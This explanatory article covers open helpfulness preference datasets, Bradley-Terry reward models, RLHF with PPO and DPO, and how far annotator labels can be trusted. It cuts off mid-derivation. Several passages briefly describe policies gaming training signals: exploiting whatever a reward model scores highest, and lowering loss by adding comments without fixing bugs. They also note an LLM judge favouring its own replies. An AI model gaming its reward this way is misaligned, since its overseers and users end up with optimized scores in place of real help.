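# Open preference datasets for helpfulness and their limits as benchmarks for aligning dialogue models

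## What a preference dataset is and how a dialogue model is trained on it

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between chatbot replies. Each comparison, called a preference pair, has one prompt and two replies, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The annotator who labels the pair can be a person or a language model. In a helpfulness dataset, the annotator's task is roughly to pick the reply that does more for the person who asked. Developers use these pairs to train dialogue models towards the kind of reply that annotators choose. Several large datasets are public, so researchers also use them to argue that one training method works better than another.

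*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair of replies that researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote by hand as a test case. The user wants help understanding how US presidential elections work. One reply is "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The other is a fluent account of the Electoral College, supposedly the result of a web search. The label marks the apology as better. The long reply wrongly gives 270 as the total number of electors (there are 538, and 270 is the majority a candidate needs) and wrongly puts the winning threshold at 250.

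The pair itself includes none of that explanation. A model trained on it receives only two texts and a mark on the preferred one, which could reflect a preference for honesty, for short replies, or for avoiding the topic of elections. The pair also doesn't record whether a user found the right answer elsewhere or believed the wrong figure.

Strength of preference is often missing too. The people who labelled Anthropic's training data could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and gave all the others equal weight. Some newer datasets keep more information. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people rate each pair of replies on a scale from -3 to +3 and justify the choice in a sentence or two. Even this dataset doesn't record outcomes, because the prompts came from logs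 of other people's chats and the people who wrote them never saw the new replies.

### From labels to scores

Labels cover only the replies that annotators happened to read. To judge new ones, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. (Anthropic's 2022 paper calls it a preference model.) The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons. It holds that the chance of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores:

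$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen reply 1.2 and the rejected reply 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick the chosen reply 69% of the time.

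Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability given to each label:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the pair above, the loss is -log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other reply, the same scores would give a loss of 1.17, and the correction to the model would be more than twice as large. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer that outputs the score to an existing language model. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

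The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the label as well as 1.2 and 0.4. A score therefore has no absolute meaning. Even if both replies to a prompt are useless, the loss still pushes the preferred one's score above the other's. The labels also don't determine how scores for different prompts compare, because adding the same amount to the scores of both replies to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

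The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one set of scores can account for everybody's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the theory, object that human preferences can form a cycle, as when A beats B on accuracy, B beats C on brevity, and C beats A on tone. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Disagreement between annotators causes a different problem, because the scores don't distinguish it from indecision. If 70% of annotators always choose the detailed reply and 30% always choose the short one, the best-fitting score difference is about 0.85. It would be the same if every annotator chose the detailed reply 70% of the time.

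### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and may not usefully answer a question. Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later training stages, gives the name and the dates in office and stops.

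Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first of those stages. The developer collects prompts with good example replies and trains the model to imitate those replies by predicting them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. SFT does not show the model that one acceptable reply is better than another, or give it examples of what to avoid. Preference training does both, and it works on whole replies instead of single tokens.

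The dialogue model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training normally starts with two copies of the SFT model: the policy, which is updated, and a frozen reference model, which the developer uses to measure how much the policy has changed. Many current recipes follow preference training with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

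### Training through a reward model: RLHF with PPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The goal is to maximize

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures drift. For a single reply, take the probability that the policy gives it, divide by the probability under the reference model, and take the logarithm. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence, and β sets how much drift costs.

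Suppose β is 0.1 and a reply earns a reward of 1.2 with a log-ratio of 4, meaning that the policy has become about 55 times as likely as the reference model to write it. After the penalty, the reply is worth 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8. A reply with a reward of 1.0 and a log-ratio of 1 is worth 1.0 - 0.1 = 0.9, so training favours it despite its lower reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy in theory would answer each prompt with the single reply that the reward model scores highest, whatever the reason for the high score.

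Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that researchers have most often used to pursue this goal. In outline, it repeats a short loop:

1. The policy generates replies to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the drift penalty.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates what reward was to be expected.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens that did better than expected and lowers that of the rest, with a limit on how much one update can change.

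The loop needs prompts but no ready-made replies. Whatever the annotators preferred reaches the policy only through the reward model, mistakes included.

### Training on the pairs directly: DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as RLHF, which has a known exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e raised to the power reward/β, and rescales so that the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Turned around, the solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

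$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

with x for the prompt, y for the reply, and Z for the rescaling factor. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible reply, which is hopeless. But Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Writing h for the log-ratio of a reply, what remains is

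$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is the reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the implied probability that an annotator prefers the chosen reply is 50%. Suppose that later the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7 times as likely as at the start) and the rejected reply has a log-ratio of -3 (about a twentieth as likely). With β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which raises the implied probability to 62% and gives a loss of 0.47.

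Log-ratios of -1 and -6 would give the same margin and the same loss. The policy would then be less likely to write the chosen reply than before training, but the loss would still have decreased because the probability of the rejected reply had fallen by a larger factor. A smaller β lets the policy drift further from the reference model. To reach an implied preference of 69%, the two log-ratios must differ by 8 when β is 0.1, but only by 1.6 when β is 0.5. Later variants such as SimPO and IPO change parts of this loss, and together with DPO they are called direct alignment algorithms.

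PPO and DPO differ in whose replies the policy learns from. PPO uses on-policy data, which are replies the policy itself has just generated. DPO ordinarily uses a fixed set of pairs, and in a public dataset these are off-policy data, written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen replies, so that it assigns higher probability to text like that in the pairs. A developer can also run DPO on on-policy data by generating new pairs with the current policy and having them labelled.

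A policy trained on fixed pairs gets no feedback on the replies it has learned to generate if the dataset contains nothing like them. PPO provides feedback on those replies, but from a reward model that may not have been trained on anything similar either.

### Three ways to use a dataset as a benchmark

Researchers also use preference datasets to measure things, and the phrase "evaluated on a preference dataset" can refer to three quite different procedures.

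One way to test a reward model is to have it predict held-out labels. The researcher trains it on some of the pairs and counts how often it gives the chosen reply the higher score on the rest. Bai and colleagues, for example, use a standard split of 95% for training and 5% for testing. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter, so 0.41 against 0.40 counts as much as 1.2 against 0.4. A DPO-trained policy can be tested the same way, with β times the log-ratio as its score. Because the held-out pairs share their annotators, prompts and source models with the training pairs, the accuracy measures how well the model predicts those annotators' choices on similar material.

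Bai and colleagues name two conditions for trusting that people will prefer a higher-scoring model at the predicted rate: the people must resemble the annotators, and the scores must stay within the range where the researchers have compared predictions with actual choices. A claim that the model is more useful also assumes that the reply people prefer when they read it is the one that helps them more afterwards. Preference pairs cannot establish this because they don't record how the replies worked out for people.

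Researchers can also compare training methods by using the same dataset for each. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from one SFT model, train it with DPO and with PPO on the same pairs, and compare the results on eleven other benchmarks, which cover skills such as factual knowledge, coding and following instructions. They use the shared dataset to control for differences in training data, not to score the models. This control is only partial, because PPO also generates new replies during training and learns from their scores.

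A comparison of training methods is relevant to users only if the benchmarks measure something users care about and each method gets a fair amount of tuning. The ranking should also hold for other datasets and starting models. A method that fits the labels more closely will look better when the labels are good and worse when they are full of annotators' quirks, so a ranking from one dataset depends partly on that dataset's labels.

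Finally, a dataset can supply test prompts. Rafailov and colleagues have each trained policy answer single-turn prompts from the test portion of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 then acts as an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better of two replies) and compares each answer with the reply that the annotator chose. The annotator's label is used only to select that reply. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

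If the prompts resemble what users ask, in the same proportions, and the judge chooses as users would, a win rate estimates how often users would prefer a policy's replies to its opponent's. But if the opponent is an old, weak model, two policies can both win nearly every comparison and still differ a good deal in practice.

In that dialogue experiment, one dataset supplied the training pairs, the test prompts and the replies the model was judged against. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by adapting to that dataset's quirks, and the win rate would not show whether users elsewhere would notice an improvement. Prompts from another source make a better test. Rafailov and colleagues did this with their summarization models, training them on Reddit posts and then testing them on news articles.

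## How the open datasets were built

A policy trained on a preference dataset picks up the dataset's quirks, which come from decisions about whose questions to use, which replies to compare, who judges them and which judgments to discard. These decisions differed greatly across the main public datasets, so "chosen" means something different in each.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the replies | Who judged | Size |
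|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part (2022) | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | The crowdworker who asked | About 118,000 pairs |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Mostly volunteers | Mostly volunteers | Several volunteers | 10,968 complete conversation trees |
| Stanford Human Preferences (2023) | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters | 385,000 pairs |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Various, through six public datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, four replies each |
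| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Mostly ChatGPT users | Language models | Over 1,000 annotators | 10,681 prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | ChatGPT users | 17 models | Over 6,400 annotators, three to five per pair | 40,476 pairs |
| TuluDPO (2024) | Varies by source | Many models | Varies by source | 272,898 pairs |

### HH-RLHF: the person who asks is also the judge

Anthropic's 2022 dataset is called HH-RLHF, where HH stands for helpful and harmless. For the helpfulness part, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers (people paid to do small online jobs) chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. Workers could ask for anything a model can do in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and wrote the next message. A typical conversation yielded about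 four comparisons. Because the conversation continued only from the chosen reply, the model's earlier replies in any later comparison are all ones the worker chose.

The researchers deliberately left "helpful" undefined. They wanted to test training techniques, not to prescribe what help is, so they mostly let workers follow their own intuitions. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. But in a longer set of instructions, they asked workers to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful and honest attempt to help, of the kind a friend or an expert would make.

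One example in those instructions is a question about the cost of flights from Dallas to Atlanta. Making up a fare of $317 is a terrible reply. Saying only that the assistant can't search the internet is good, but less helpful than also estimating a few hundred dollars from the distance. In another example, a cat owner has just got a dog. The researchers mark down a reply that asks for a description of the pets, because the assistant doesn't need one to start helping, and a reply that credits its advice to a son named Cody, because the assistant has no son.

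The label mixes helpfulness with honesty by design, as far as workers could tell an honest reply from a dishonest one. Bai and colleagues asked workers to check facts but did not expect much checking. They found that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

The researchers recruited most of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, inviting people in the United States with a "master" qualification. About 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these people by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming that someone who writes well and asks interesting things will also judge well. They kept a list of "select" workers for the rest of the project and hired more people through another platform, Upwork.

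The researchers did not screen workers by whether their choices matched other people's. They had tried having workers review one another's conversations, but choosing between replies got harder as the conversations got more sophisticated. Workers who often raised difficult topics therefore tended to get low agreement scores, and filtering on agreement would have removed some of the people the researchers most wanted. The drawback is that the labels depend heavily on the tastes of a small group. Of the 28 select workers in the demographic table, 19 were white, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and none was over 54.

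The researchers told workers to click near the middle of the strength scale when both replies were equally good or bad. Dropping the weakest preferences therefore removed many pairs in which the worker saw little difference. The dataset contains no ties, and clear preferences look more common in it than they were in the original conversations.

Bai and colleagues collected the helpfulness data in three tranches:

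- The first has 44,000 comparisons. The replies came from an early model that had learned to behave roughly as if it always had some example dialogues of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in its prompt.
- The second has 52,000. The same kind of model wrote several candidates per turn, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the first tranche selected among them.
- The third has 22,000. The replies came from RLHF-trained models, which the researchers replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

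The replies improved from one tranche to the next, and the authors expect that choosing between two good replies is harder than choosing between two mediocre ones. The workforce also changed over the same period, so a researcher who trains on one tranche and tests on another changes both the replies and, to some extent, the people judging them. In less than 10% of the third tranche, Upwork workers edited one of the replies, and the researchers stored the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected.

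A separate harmlessness dataset has another 44,000 comparisons. Workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, whereas in the helpfulness dataset they picked the more helpful one.

Of all the large open datasets, HH-RLHF comes closest to recording whether a reply helped the person who asked, because the same person wrote the question, read both replies and chose between them. But these people were doing a job, and the researchers sent select workers ideas for things to try, such as having the assistant rewrite a Reddit post in the style of a newspaper article, or asking it whether it has a family. A worker who asks how to introduce a dog to a cat may own neither animal, and would then be choosing the advice that sounds better without ever finding out whether it works.

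### OpenAssistant: volunteers on both sides

A year later, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released OpenAssistant, which they describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote nearly all the replies as well as the questions. The researchers wanted to make good human feedback data more accessible, because it is expensive and the companies that had it usually kept it private.

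The data is organized as trees. One volunteer writes an opening message, several others answer it as the assistant would, and further volunteers continue from those answers as the user. The website handed out this work one message at a time, so a conversation can have a different author at every turn. The full release has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which English and Spanish are by far the most common. Of these messages, 8,576 are synthetic, and people submitted the rest. Most of the 66,497 trees contain only an opening message, and 10,968 are complete.

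Other volunteers put the answers to a message in order of preference by dragging them up or down. Kilcher and colleagues gave them much more definite rules than Anthropic's workers had:

- Factual accuracy and helpfulness come first.
- An answer that admits ignorance ranks below a correct one and above an incorrect one.
- Volunteers should penalise missing warnings, poor formatting, and padding that obscures the information.
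- Neither length nor the volunteer's personal beliefs should count.

Under these rules, the apology in Anthropic's election example beats the fluent but wrong account of the Electoral College. The label records how well an answer meets a written standard, as judged by people who mostly had not asked the question. The website did not always support that standard, since it showed volunteers writing answers a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages.

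Several people ranked each set of answers, and the researchers merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. The rule counts how many rankers prefer each answer to each other answer. It then accepts these pairwise results one by one, strongest first, and skips any that would create a cycle. For example, if three people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B, then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The method accepts the first two results and skips the third, which gives the order A, B, C. The preference pair for A and C therefore has A as the chosen answer, although four of the seven people preferred C. Skipping such results guarantees that the merged data for a message contains no cycles, which the Bradley-Terry model couldn't reproduce anyway. But the final ranks alone don't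 show that the raters disagreed.

Volunteers earned points, with extra points when others ranked their answers highly, and the site published leaderboards. A few very active users contributed a significant share of the data. Some people pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but acknowledge that these checks cannot catch every one.

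### Stanford Human Preferences: votes on a forum

Researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from judgements that people had already made. Each example has a Reddit post that asks a question or gives an instruction, and two comments that answer it directly. The dataset card lists 385,000 preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice.

Reddit scores alone are a poor guide to which reply people preferred, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. The researchers therefore pair two comments only if the later one has the higher score. For example, if a comment posted at 9:00 has a score of 40 and one posted at noon has a score of 65, the noon comment becomes the chosen reply because it scored higher with less exposure. If the scores were reversed, the two would not form a pair, because the morning comment might owe its lead to its head start. Stevens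 (2023) explains in *Predicting Helpful Responses* that this rule lets researchers infer which reply the forum community preferred.

The rule removes one obvious distortion, but the label still records forum readers' approval. The person who posted the question has at most one vote among many. Readers can upvote legal advice because it is clear or funny, or because they share the writer's indignation, and few of them will learn whether it proved sound. The later commenter could also read the earlier answers and improve on them. People wrote both replies for a forum audience, so the pairs are weak evidence of how readers would choose between two chatbot replies.

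### UltraFeedback: GPT-4 as the annotator

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue that limits on money, time and annotators' knowledge had kept human-labeled datasets small or confined to narrow tasks. By their count, OpenAssistant supplied 17,966 pairs and Anthropic's helpfulness data 118,263. A language model can label far more for less money, and its labels should get better as models improve. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant suffered from simple prompts and limited checks on annotators, and that HH-RLHF also took its responses from a narrow choice of weak models. They were promoting a competing dataset, but Bai and colleagues also report that they used no sophisticated quality controls for HH-RLHF.

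Cui and colleagues took the 63,967 prompts in UltraFeedback from six public datasets. About 20,000 are from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and 10,000 each are from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. Many of the others come from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks with reference answers. The rest are from FalseQA and TruthfulQA, which contain questions designed to draw out false answers. TruthfulQA is also a common benchmark, so anyone testing an UltraFeedback-trained policy on it should first remove those prompts from the training data.

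For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Pythia-12B. They included large and small versions of the same model family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad replies. For each reply, they also added a randomly chosen principle to the instructions, such as being truthful, which made the replies differ more. This produced 255,864 replies.

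GPT-4 then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- **instruction-following:** whether the reply does what the prompt asked
- **truthfulness:** whether it fits the facts and avoids contradicting itself
- **honesty:** whether it expresses uncertainty where it should
- **helpfulness:** whether it gives useful and correct information

For each aspect, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description of what each score meant and required it to give a reason for its score. GPT-4 scored all four replies to a prompt together, which the researchers expected to keep its scoring consistent. In a separate request for each reply, they had GPT-4 act as a tutor, write a critique and give one overall score.

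For their own reward model, Cui and colleagues turned GPT-4's ratings into preference pairs by averaging each reply's four aspect scores and treating the reply with the higher average as better. Suppose reply A gets 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, an average of 4.0. Reply B gets 4, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 4.25. B becomes the chosen reply, although GPT-4 rated A as more helpful. A researcher who used only the helpfulness scores would choose A instead.

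Four replies can form six pairs, which would give about 384,000 pairs across all the prompts. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because tied replies form no pair. Researchers who train with DPO often use a smaller, "binarized" version with one chosen and one rejected reply per prompt. This version omits the scores' finer distinctions, and whoever builds it has to choose which score decides the winner.

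Zephyr, an open chatbot, was trained on pairs that relied on the overall score from the critique step. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted these pairs by the rating of the chosen reply, looked through the top of the list, and found a strong mismatch between the overall scores and the quality of the replies. GPT-4, the annotator, had written highly negative critiques of some replies with top scores, and training rewarded those replies. Argilla made a curated version of the dataset and used it to train a Zephyr-style model called Notus.

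Cui and colleagues also recommend the aspect scores over the overall score, because a reward model trained with the overall scores did worse on one of their four human-labelled test sets. Their possible explanations are that separate aspects give a more precise assessment than one number and that GPT-4 was less consistent when it graded replies one at a time.

Even with a cleaner score, some labels are arbitrary. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, an analysis of five open DPO datasets, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out that the chosen and rejected replies in UltraFeedback sometimes have the same score. The DPO loss treats the labels on these tied pairs like any others.

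Merging the aspects also settles conflicts between values. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) compared the labels on 500 random pairs from the binarized dataset with the judgments of three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but a scorer trained to assess safety agreed on only 45.2%, slightly less than chance. The paper presents this as a sign that the labels encode one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. The safety part of that interpretation needs some caution, because Cui and colleagues did not deliberately add safety conversations and none of their four aspects covers harm. If most prompts raise no safety issue, a safety scorer would agree with the labels about half the time even without any conflict of values, and 45.2% is not far below that. The result does show that a high rank in UltraFeedback does not guarantee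 safety.

### What changes when a model gives the verdict

When a model does the annotating, each label is that model's output under a particular set of instructions. Wang and colleagues describe two weaknesses of GPT-4 in this role. First, it identifies the better reply in only 86.0% of the cases in RewardBench, a test for reward models, while the best reward models trained on human labels score well above that. They also argue that RewardBench has become a poor test of the strongest reward models, partly because its makers used GPT-4 to decide some of the correct answers. Second, GPT-4 tends to favor its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. This matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 was one of the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes judged its own replies.

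A third difficulty is legal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page lists the dataset under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. But OpenAI's terms of use apply to text from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues warn that these terms can restrict the use of such datasets in some commercial settings. HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant used human judges, so their permissive licences (MIT and Apache 2.0) don't have this complication.

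Nectar, released in November 2023, a month after UltraFeedback, took the same approach despite these drawbacks. It also contains only English text, and its labels are again GPT-4's judgments of the replies.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the four aspects and the scale from 1 to 5 but changes how replies are paired. It uses active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples that should teach a model most, and sends only the selected pairs to a large language model for scoring. This judge scores each reply independently, whereas Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 grade all four together for consistency. The researchers compared several judges, prompts and scoring methods before settling on theirs, and they say they don't aim to replace human preferences fully. Selecting pairs this way makes labelling more efficient, but the pairs are not a random sample of the comparisons a user would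 face, which matters if the dataset is used as a test.

### The HelpSteer series: trained raters and stricter filters

NVIDIA kept using human annotators and tried to improve the quality of their work. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in November 2023, annotators received detailed guidelines with examples, took a training course and completed trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. Staff then reviewed the annotations both by hand and with automated checks. Because no OpenAI model wrote the labels, NVIDIA could release the data under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows commercial use as long as the user gives credit.

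More than 1,000 annotators for HelpSteer2 rated single replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, instead of comparing two replies. These ratings contain more information than a bare preference, but turning them into pairs requires a formula, and the choice of formula can change which reply is preferred. Djuhera and colleagues used mean scores. A plain mean of all five ratings can favor the worse reply, because complexity and verbosity don't measure how good a reply is. For example, a short reply with 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, 2 for complexity and 1 for verbosity has a mean of 3.0. A wordier reply with 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, in the same order, has a mean of 3.4 and becomes the chosen one, although raters found it less helpful and less correct.

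In October 2024, NVIDIA researchers added direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, which has 9,125 pairs. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to harder material in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 18,638 general pairs, 8,857 on programming, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked in specialist pools. Annotators needed a relevant degree for technical questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part.

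The prompts come from real conversations in ShareGPT and WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Two different models replied to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 whose terms allow commercial use. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the longer conversations, Wang and colleagues had these models rewrite the assistant's earlier turns, but they left the user's messages unchanged. A user who wrote "make the second one shorter" was responding to a list from ChatGPT, but the annotator may see that request after a reply with no second item. The prompts are closer to real use than those in HH-RLHF, but some of the conversations combine real user messages with replies those users never saw.

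Annotators compared two replies on a scale from -3 to +3 with no zero, so they could not declare a tie. They rated one reply "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or marked that neither was valid. They could look things up on the internet but not ask a language model. For code, the researchers also asked them to consider whether the reply had enough comments and followed common style conventions, so the labels on code pairs partly reflect readability.

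The researchers then filtered the results in several steps:

1. They dropped a pair if even one annotator found both replies invalid.
2. If a pair had more than three ratings, they kept the three closest to each other.
3. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points.
4. They averaged the three and rounded to a whole number.

Suppose five people rate a pair +3, +2, +2, -1 and -3, where a positive number means that the second reply is better. The three closest ratings are +3, +2 and +2, so the label is +2, a solid preference for the second reply. The label doesn't show that two people preferred the first reply. Ratings of +1, +1 and -1 also pass the filter, and their average rounds to 0. The researchers released such ties but left them out when they trained reward models.

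This filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes honest disagreement. Wang and colleagues drop widely disputed pairs, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. The remaining pairs are mostly ones on which trained raters agree. The dataset's agreement figures are calculated after filtering, so they will be higher than those for the raw ratings.

The recorded strength of a preference may depend partly on which company managed the annotators. Scale AI ran the general, technical and code parts, where annotators most often rated one reply or the other "better". Translated ran the multilingual part, where labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the replies to them more alike. Their data can't separate these explanations,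 so a +2 in one part may not mean the same as a +2 in another.

### Mixtures

Many researchers now train on mixtures of existing datasets. Skywork-Preference, from October 2024, combines selected English datasets, some annotated by humans and others by models. According to Wang and colleagues, both it and a similar mixture, INF-ORM-Preference, include HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard. A "chosen" label can therefore come from a trained rater in one row and a language model in the next. The Bradley-Terry loss treats both kinds of label the same when a reward model is trained on the mixture.

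TuluDPO, built for the Tülu 3 models, is the largest of the widely used mixtures for DPO. Its 272,898 pairs come from more than seven sources, including UltraFeedback and WildChat, and combine on-policy with off-policy replies. Djuhera and colleagues note that each pair includes only its text and label, which makes it hard to find out why a given reply was chosen.

In the same analysis, Djuhera and colleagues cover Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that needed no judge. Its maker took working programs and inserted bugs. The working version is the chosen one, which makes the label unusually objective. But the chosen version also has explanatory comments that the rejected version lacks. Djuhera and colleagues found that in some pairs the two programs do the same thing and only the comments differ. A policy can therefore lower its loss on this data by learning to write more comments, whether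 or not it learns to avoid bugs.

Mixtures also make it possible to filter one dataset with a model trained on another. Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from about 190,000 pairs in five datasets. They kept a pair only if a separate reward model also scored the chosen reply higher, and they applied further tests for prompt quality and topic balance. This removes many pairs with reversed labels. But the reward model's training data included HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and UltraFeedback, so the check is not independent of the labels it is meant to correct. A second reward model gave broadly similar results, which suggests that the outcome didn't depend on one model's peculiarities, though both models could share a bias. Because every remaining label matches a reward model's scores, UltraMix also lacks the pairs in which a person had good reasons to prefer the reply that the model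 scored lower.

Some open datasets also share data. Djuhera and colleagues had to remove duplicates when they built UltraMix, because a substantial part of UltraFeedback is also in TuluDPO. If a training method does well on both UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, some of GPT-4's judgments from 2023 have counted twice.

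## How far the labels can be trusted

A label records one annotator's choice, which is weak evidence about which reply is better if a second competent annotator would often have picked the other one. Researchers usually check this by having someone else label a sample of the pairs and counting how often the choices match, a measure called inter-annotator agreement. Low agreement means much of what a model could learn from the labels is chance or personal taste. Annotators can also agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove the labels are right.

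### Agreement between annotators

To check the labels in HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues labelled about 320 of its test pairs themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them, which they call poor compared with similar projects. They suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward models predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately on these pairs than on the full test set, by several percentage points. With 320 pairs, the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. The test set also mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so agreement on helpfulness alone could differ.

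Two people choosing at random would still match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For HH-RLHF, kappa is (0.63 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50), or 0.26.

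Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, and they treat anything above 0.8 as strong agreement. But they calculated it differently. Their annotators used a scale from -3 to +3, so they chose a weighted kappa, in which the cost of a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference on the same pair}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

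When disagreement is scored as the squared difference between two ratings, +3 and -3 score 36, while +3 and +2 score 1. Ratings of +1 and -1 score 4, and so do +3 and +1, although the annotators chose different replies in the first case and the same reply in the second. If a researcher trains just on which reply won, only the disagreement between +1 and -1 reverses the label.

Filtering further raises the weighted kappa of 0.89, because a pair stayed in the dataset only if its three closest ratings lay within 2 points of each other. The most disputed ratings that can pass this filter, such as +1, +1 and +3, have an average squared difference of about 2.7. The final labels have a standard deviation of 1.95, which implies an average squared difference of about 7.6 between ratings of unrelated pairs. By this rough calculation, the weighted kappa would be about 0.65 even if every surviving pair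 were as disputed as the filter allows. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to the filter, strict recruitment and quality control. Agreement between two specialists on new, unfiltered pairs would probably be lower than 0.89.

### What noise does to a score

The 63% figure allows an estimate of how much annotators' errors distort a benchmark. Suppose that every pair has one truly better reply, that both annotators pick it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

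$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.755$$

Each annotator is then right about 75.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would also score only 75.5% against one annotator's labels, because it would lose a point whenever the annotator was wrong. A reward model with true accuracy a matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

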